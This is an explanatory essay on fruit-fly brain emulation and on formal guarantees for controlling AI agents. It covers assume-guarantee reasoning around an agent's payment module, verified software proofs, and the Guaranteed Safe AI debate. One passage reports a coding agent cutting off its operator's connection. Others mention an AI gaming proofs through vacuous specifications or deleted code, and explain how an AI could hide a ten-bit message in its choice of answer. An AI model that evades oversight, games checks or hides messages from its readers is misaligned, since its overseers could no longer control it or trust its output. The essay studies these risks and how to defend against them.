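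Eon Systems acknowledges several limits of its emulated fly. Its engineers chose the links between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily and used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain. They call the visual activity "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. They also write that the emulation does not prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

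### Was it an upload?

Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, nevertheless announced on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body model hides the brain model's errors. The controllers produce a steady walk even if the brain model's signals are noisy or badly timed, so even random signals might produce movement that looks like a fly's. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, calls this the "puppet effect".

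The virtual world may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at a time. Three rules could send similar commands to the same controllers: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise, walk towards the food. A viewer could not tell from the video whether the brain model or these rules were sending the commands.

This objection applies to the video more than to the brain model. Shiu and colleagues had used the model without a body to predict which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions.

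### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately absurd animal to show how misleading realistic movement can be. They connected a model of a nematode worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body. Random connections carried signals from the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons. A neural network, trained to imitate recordings of real flies, translated the worm's motor signals into commands for the fly's legs.

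The combined system walked like a fly, even though worms have no legs. Training changed only the translating network, so Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain. They did not test this, and a reviewer asked them to. Another reviewer pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the worm's wiring may have contributed a useful rhythm.

The experiment shows that a realistic walk is poor evidence that a brain model is realistic. It does not show that Eon's brain model was equally irrelevant, because Eon did not train a translator in this way.

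Similar doubts apply to many of the videos that followed the release of a male fly's brain map in September 2026. One shows a virtual fly playing a rhythm game. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that the video's creator said the fly was overtrained on a single song and made little use of what it saw. The new map is still useful for emulation because it includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon had to use controllers in its place.

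### Scrambling the wiring

Researchers can measure the wiring's contribution by scrambling it and leaving everything else the same. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, did this with a model of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They used Shiu's settings and trained nothing. The fly had to find 32 sources of an odour, spread over nine arenas with walls:

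| Version | Sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Scrambled wiring, with the same number of connections for each neuron | 18% |
| Measured wiring with the mushroom body disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |

The mushroom body is a brain region that flies use to learn about smells. In a separate test, the researchers replayed a successful fly's leg commands without sensory feedback, from a starting position turned by 30 degrees. The fly reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when its brain could respond to what it sensed.

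These results make a strong case that both the wiring and the senses matter, but a hand-written rule worked out which way to turn. It compared the odour on the fly's two sides. The brain model supplied a number v, which was positive if the mushroom body's output favoured approach and negative if it favoured avoidance. When v was positive, the rule multiplied the stride on the side with the stronger odour by

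1 − 0.8 × e × v

where e measures the difference in odour, from 0 to 1. Suppose e is 0.5. With the measured wiring, v averaged 1.41, so the legs on that side took strides 44% as long as usual and the fly turned towards the odour. With scrambled wiring, v was 0.11 and the strides were 96% as long, so the fly hardly turned.

In a smaller arena with three sources, flies without a working mushroom body reached none. When the researchers fixed v at 1.44, these flies reached all three, and flies with scrambled wiring reached 2.55 on average. A single constant could therefore replace the mushroom body's 4,608 neurons for this task. Minnick and colleagues had also used the measured wiring's output to set the scale of v, so flies with scrambled wiring might have done better in the main test with a scale suited to their weaker output.

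A constant cannot change through learning, however. The researchers also simulated punishment by weakening some of the mushroom body's output connections while the fly smelled the odour. Afterwards v fell to −0.33, and all 20 flies turned away from the source. But punishment without the odour had almost the same effect. About 68% of the mushroom body's main cells fired whatever the fly smelled, compared with 5–10% in a real fly. The simulated fly learned to avoid the odour specifically only after the researchers reduced the strength of one class of connections earlier in the smell system to 15% of its original value.

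### What a scramble changes

Other experiments differ on how much the measured wiring helps. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained to make a virtual fly walk. On the sharpest turns, the network with a fly's wiring had an average angle error of 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 degrees for a scrambled version and 13.9 for an ordinary neural network.

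In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved virtual animals that had to find food. By the end, animals that started with scrambled wiring did better than those that started with a simplified version of a fly's wiring. Scrambling had created shortcuts from smell to movement, which carried about 10.6% of the output from the smell neurons, compared with 0.012% in the fly. When Park kept the connections at the sensory and motor ends and scrambled only those in between, the advantage almost disappeared on average. Animals that started with the fly's wiring also did better when Park added shortcuts to it.

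A network with scrambled wiring can also produce the right behaviour through the wrong internal activity. Flies keep track of their direction with a ring of neurons that works like a compass. In a pilot experiment for *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), researchers trained networks to do this. Heavily scrambled networks remembered a direction in short tests as well as networks with real wiring did, but the scrambled networks' activity did not form a ring. Carboncopies Foundation wants emulations to pass tests of this kind of internal activity, because a test of behaviour alone would miss the difference.

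### Spaun

Eon started with a measured brain and added hand-chosen links to a body. In 2012, Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo took almost the opposite approach with their brain model Spaun. They chose what each part should do, then used a program to calculate connections between simulated neurons that would produce that behavior.

Spaun originally had 2.5 million neurons, according to *Automatic Optimization of the Computation Graph in the Nengo Neural Network Simulator*. It receives 28-by-28-pixel images and answers by writing with a simulated arm. It can perform eight tasks, such as copying a drawing, memorising a list and counting.

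In Spaun, the activity of a group of neurons represents a vector, a list of numbers. One vector might stand for the digit 7 and another for the task of counting. The designers specify a function that one group should compute from another's vector. The program then chooses the connection strengths that minimize the squared error.

Spaun's action rules work in a similar way. A rule might be "if the task is counting and the count is unfinished, add one". The neurons score each rule by how closely its condition matches the current state. Suppose the state is (0.9, 0.1) and two rules have the conditions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1. A part modelled on the basal ganglia, a brain region involved in choosing actions, then suppresses the rule with the lower score. ACT-R also fires one rule at a time, but Spaun carries out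 its rules through connections between neurons.

This makes the rules less exact. Every operation adds noise, so a long series of steps can degrade the symbols. Gosmann and Eliasmith made common operations up to 25 times more accurate in *Optimizing Semantic Pointer Representations for Symbol-Like Processing in Spiking Neural Networks* (2016), but an ordinary production system does not have this problem.

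Later versions of Spaun are larger. One with almost 4 million neurons initially took about two and a half hours to simulate one second. Better software reduced this to 31 minutes, and a version for graphics processors took 66 seconds. *Exploiting semantic information in a spiking neural SLAM system* mentions a version with more than 6 million neurons and 20 billion connections, and uses the same architecture for a system that builds a map as it moves.

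Spaun's designers specified its functions instead of copying a brain's wiring, so it does not emulate any particular brain. Eliasmith (2014) argues in *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models* that Spaun's advantage is that it produces behavior. Researchers can compare its reaction times and errors with people's, which they could not do with other large brain models of the time.

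### How far emulation has got

Zanichelli and colleagues require a "whole brain" model to include at least 90% of a brain's neurons. Fly models can meet this requirement, but no brain model they assessed scored highly on every measure of realism. Most leave out the chemicals that change how groups of neurons behave. Shiu, who worked on Eon's fly, co-wrote the report.

A wiring map also doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs, so researchers need recordings of a living brain as well. As of 2025, nobody had simultaneously recorded 90% of the individual neurons in any animal. The closest recordings covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a nematode's nervous system.

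Emulating a human brain is much further off. The largest piece of human brain that researchers had mapped in enough detail to see synapses was about a cubic millimetre. It contained about 16,000 identified cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Images of a whole human brain in this detail would take up at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes.

### Human emulations with software

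Any account of human emulations working with symbolic software is therefore speculative. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation included a simulated body and environment. The economist Robin Hanson went further in *The Age of Em* (2016) and imagined an economy of emulated workers.

The simplest way to combine an emulated person with a symbolic system is to let the person use it as a tool. An emulated accountant could open a tax program on a virtual screen, type in the figures and read the result. Nobody would need to understand the accountant's brain to connect the two. The accountant could still enter the wrong figures or ignore the answer, as people and language models do. Speed could be a new problem, because the typical emulation Hanson describes runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain. A program that took one second to answer would seem to the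 accountant to take about 17 minutes.

Engineers might instead replace part of the brain or add a new part, which Bostrom makes a case for in *Superintelligence* (2014). Human brains have specialised machinery for vision, which makes seeing feel effortless, but none that evolved for programming or engineering. A digital mind could have new modules for such subjects. An accountant with a built-in tax module might know what someone owed without consciously looking it up.

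Building hand-written code into an emulated brain would be much harder than giving the emulation a screen. Engineers would have to find which patterns of activity represent "income" or "tax rate" in that person's brain, translate them into symbols, and return the answer in a form the emulated neurons could use. These patterns would probably differ between people and change as a person learned. Hanson expects early emulations to have only minor modifications, because people can copy a brain without understanding it well enough to redesign it.

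In the fly experiments, the constant that replaced the mushroom body got the flies to their food, but a pair of steering neurons still fired less than half as often as normal. The researchers noticed this only because they measured more than whether the flies found food. Anyone replacing part of a human brain would have far more to check and would know much less about what to look for.

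## When control of one module extends to the whole system

A hand-written module can work correctly inside a system that still does the wrong thing. Engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to work out when a property of one module also holds for the whole system.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Cliff Jones, Jayadev Misra, Mani Chandy and other computer scientists developed assume-guarantee reasoning around 1980 for programs that run concurrently. An engineer describes each module with a statement of the form "if the inputs satisfy A, the behaviour satisfies G". To establish G, someone has to prove that statement and also show that the parts supplying the inputs ensure A. Those parts have their own assumptions, and the chain ends in assumptions that nobody can prove, such as that the memory chips work.

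Suppose an office lets a language-model agent read invoices and request payments. A hand-written payment module approves a request only if the bank account belongs to a listed supplier and the warehouse has recorded a delivery. Here the assumption A is that the list and the delivery records are correct, and the guarantee G is that the office pays only suppliers who have delivered. A programmer can prove G from A in a few lines, but A may be false if the clerk who maintains the list makes a mistake or is misinformed.

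Modules can also depend on each other. Suppose a second program copies every account the office paid this month into next month's list. Each month's payments are then correct if that month's list is, and the next list is correct if those payments are. This circular argument is valid only if the first list is correct and each program works properly as long as the other has done so up to that point, in which case neither program can be the first to fail.

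### Five conditions

The office can make a payment it did not want in only a few ways. The payment may have bypassed the module, for example because the agent typed the company's card number into a website. If the module approved the payment, it may have broken its specification, either because its code was wrong from the start or because something altered the code. If it followed the specification, then either its inputs were false or the specification allows payments the office doesn't want. For example, the rule above lets the office pay the same invoice twice, because both times the supplier is on the list and has delivered.

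Control of the module therefore extends to all the office's payments if these conditions hold:

- Every payment passes through the module.
- The module's inputs are correct.
- Its specification matches what people meant.
- Its code meets the specification.
- Nothing else in the system can alter it.

The last condition must be enforced when the rest of the system includes a capable agent, as RHO's developers learned when a coding agent cut off its operator's connection. Even if all five conditions hold, they secure only G, so the agent can still, for example, write a rude letter to a supplier.

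### Adding up the failures

Suppose the inputs are wrong for 1% of payments, 0.1% of payments bypass the module, and the module errs on 0.01%. Suppose also that the specification is right and nothing alters the module. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which mathematicians call the union bound:

P(wrong payment) ≤ 1% + 0.1% + 0.01% = 1.11%

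This holds whether or not the failures are independent. The true figure may be lower, because failures can coincide and some do no harm. The bound also shows where improvement would help:

| Improvement | Limit on the failure rate | Expected wrong payments in 10,000, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11% | 111 |
| The module never errs | 1.10% | 110 |
| No payment bypasses the module | 1.01% | 101 |
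| Half as many wrong inputs | 0.61% | 61 |

Proving the module's code correct would prevent about one wrong payment in 10,000 at best, while halving the input errors could prevent 50.

These percentages describe ordinary business. A fraudster who finds a way to bypass the module will use it every time, so the 0.1% no longer applies. The calculation also accounts poorly for mistakes in the specification, because the module will allow the same unwanted payment whenever the case comes up.

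### A verified library with two faults

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a new version of the widely used data compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break lean-zip.

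The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent looking for faults would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running the program on many random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. It ran lean-zip's code 105 million times in about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code but two faults elsewhere.

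One fault was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which reads a file's size from the archive's header and requests that much memory without checking whether the size is plausible. A 156-byte archive whose header lists a size of several billion gigabytes crashes the program. Nobody had written a specification for this code, so no proof covered it.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. The computer's arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and may read far more data into them, overwriting adjacent memory. Lean-zip's proofs assumed that the runtime was correct, so the proof of G rested on a false assumption. The fault affected every version of Lean at the time.

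The test is good evidence that the verified code has few memory errors, but it does not show how much the proofs contributed. Lean's language design prevents many memory errors even in unverified programs, and the agent credited Lean's type system. A search for crashes also tends to miss wrong answers, which the main theorem excludes. An older test of CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, shows the effect of proofs more clearly. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues fuzzed it and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

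### Proofs for 123 libraries

Lean-zip was new code, written to be verified. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries already in use. The libraries had no formal specifications, but their developers had written fuzz tests, short programs that feed random data to a library. The project automatically turned 239 of these tests into theorems. Each theorem states that for every input under 64 megabytes, the test finishes without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

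Fuzzing can try only a tiny share of the inputs that such a theorem covers. There are 4.3 billion possible four-byte inputs, about 40 times as many as the whole lean-zip test ran. Claude found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. It repaired the libraries and proved the repaired versions. Claude could have made a proof easy by removing any code that might crash, so the scoring penalised repairs and gave credit for proving which inputs a repair affected. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

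A theorem about a fuzz test of a library covers only what that test does with the library. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small invented library that lets a program read a block of data in pieces. The library should limit each request to the bytes that remain, but it uses the size of the whole block as the limit. If a program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte block and then asks for 40 more, the last 16 bytes it gets come from beyond the end of the block. The fuzz test reads only once, from the start, where both limits are the same, so the proof succeeds even though the library is faulty.

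Lim and colleagues found that the fuzz tests for 29 of the real libraries called an average of 22.1% of the available functions. They had AI agents write broader tests, which turn the input into any sequence of calls that the library's rules permit. These tests cover 89.3% of the functions. A proof about one of these tests would apply to every program that follows the library's rules, so assumption A would be that the program follows those rules.

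Such proofs will be harder to write. Claude could follow the program from start to finish when the sequence of calls was fixed, but for sequences of any length it needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted call. In the invented library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the block, which the bug violates. Lim and colleagues published their tests as challenges for others to prove.

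The project's theorems also rest on a model of the computer. They apply to programs that are compiled for RISC-V processors and run one thread at a time under a simplified Linux, so they don't cover the same library compiled for an ordinary laptop. Other teams are extending the models. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days, with a proof that covers several processor cores working at once.

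### The specification gap

Rocq's kernel checked the roughly 1.27 million lines of proof that the agents wrote for xv6, but people still have to read the final theorem and the definitions it uses to decide whether this is the theorem they wanted. The specification gap is the difference between a formal specification and what people meant by it.

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three questions about code that a language model has written and verified: whether the verifier accepted the proof, whether the proof refers to the specification at all, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted. A program can check the first two. But if a model defines a "valid payment" as any payment, it can prove that the payment module makes only valid payments, and both checks will pass.

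Lean-zip's main theorem has a milder gap. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it, because running one after the other gives back the original. The theorem therefore doesn't show that compressed data is smaller, or that other zlib programs can read it. Lean-zip relies on further proofs and an existing set of tests for that. A theorem that excludes crashes leaves a larger gap, since a program can pay an invoice twice without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs like this, which break a program's unwritten rules and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

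The gap is smallest where a precise standard already exists. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that, in the project with Theorem, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. Claude proved that an interpreter for part of Python matched a formal description of the language. To test that description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the team already knew about the unusual cases in which they differed.

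Writing a specification can also be useful before anyone proves anything. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Boris Cherny had Claude describe one of Anthropic's software packages in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not a way to establish that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

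### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of guarantee to AI systems that act in the physical world. Their design adds a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to the AI system. The world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The AI system's output takes effect only if the verifier has a proof that the output meets the specification according to the world model, so nobody has to prove anything about the neural network. The project with Theorem has the same three parts for software: a model of the processor and Linux, a theorem that excludes crashes, and Rocq's kernel.

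*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, addresses many critics' doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough. It argues that the model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. The office robot's shield used such a model, which predicted that each step would use 1 or 2 units of charge but not when a wheel would slip. That caution kept the robot from making its trips to the front door, and a verifier with a vague model would also rule out some useful actions.

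The co-author would also have a monitor compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a backup controller if they diverge. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, likes the monitor but comments that it would be pointless if there were a guarantee. A guarantee and a monitor are compatible if the proof shows that A secures G and the monitor watches A. The system's safety then depends on how quickly the monitor responds, and some failures of A leave no time to react.

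Critics also doubt that people can specify safety. The co-author answers that a specification only has to list the states the system must avoid, not everything people value. It can be narrower still and require only that a simple backup controller could always recover. A reader of the original proposal objected that a plan may avoid every catastrophe on the list and still be highly undesirable.

The hardest case is an AI system that can manipulate the people who read its answers, which the proposal is meant to prevent. Another critic asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology. The co-author proposes limiting what an answer can convey. If there are 1,024 valid timetables, an AI system could hide a ten-bit message by choosing which one to give, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If it must also prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or decline, which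 conveys at most one bit. The critic asked how much economically valuable work has a single, provably correct answer.

Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly that advocates cite closed, well-understood subjects to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of current general AI to argue that it is needed. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The co-author accepts that it does not suit chatbots and recommends it for systems such as power grids and supply chains.

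The co-author also predicted that AI would make formal proofs much cheaper, and this has happened. The reply cites provers that solved 63% of a set of contest problems. By OpenNET's count, Claude had written about 180 million lines of checked proof for the software libraries by October 2026. But human psychology, unlike a processor, was not designed to follow exact rules. None of the software projects modelled people or a power grid, so they don't provide the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds wanted. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* makes a narrower case that fits the evidence better. It recommends formal methods for protecting the software behind banking, energy and private messaging from AI-assisted attacks, not as a general solution to AI safety.

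### Many services or one network

A module is easier to specify if it has a narrow job. In his 2019 report "Reframing Superintelligence", Eric Drexler argued that people could build even very advanced AI as a collection of services instead of one agent with long-term goals. Each service would have a defined task and limited time and resources. One might translate letters, another might design circuits, and others might test their work. Services could also automate AI research, so AI could speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself. In the office, a translation service would have no access to the bank account, so nobody would have to prove that it never misuses it.

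The main objection is that networks trained as a whole outperform systems with fixed boundaries between their parts, because a boundary discards information. Suppose one service reads a smudged word in a letter as "advice" with a probability of 51% and "invoice" with 49%, and passes only "advice" to the service that sorts the letters. In letters from this supplier, that word is "invoice" nine times out of ten. Combining both facts makes "invoice" about 90% likely (0.49 × 9 ÷ (0.49 × 9 + 0.51)), but the sorting service never receives the 49%. Engineers could add probabilities to the interface, but they would have to anticipate what other information might be useful. End-to-end training can find that information because it adjusts every part of the network in response to errors in the final answer.

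Experience since 2019 mostly supports the objection. A single language model can now translate letters, write programs and prove theorems, work that separate services would do in Drexler's design. Luthra (2026) defends modules in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* by analogy with the brain, which has regions that specialise in faces, motion and colour. Luthra also argues that a failure in one module does not destabilise the others, but this is true only if the others can detect the failure. Otherwise the false output becomes the next module's input, like the wrong delivery records in the payment example. Luthra's design includes feedback that could catch such errors, but the paper's small experiment measured the stability of features inside a language model and did not test whether a modular system can compete with an end-to-end one.

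The objection applies to boundaries within a computation, and much less to limits on what a system may do with the result. The office can let one large network read an invoice and work out the amount owed, while still requiring every payment to go through the payment module. Coding agents already work this way, with permission rules around a general model. These limits also slow things down, because each approval takes time. An office that lets its agent pay small invoices directly will save its clerks some work, but those payments will no longer go through the module.
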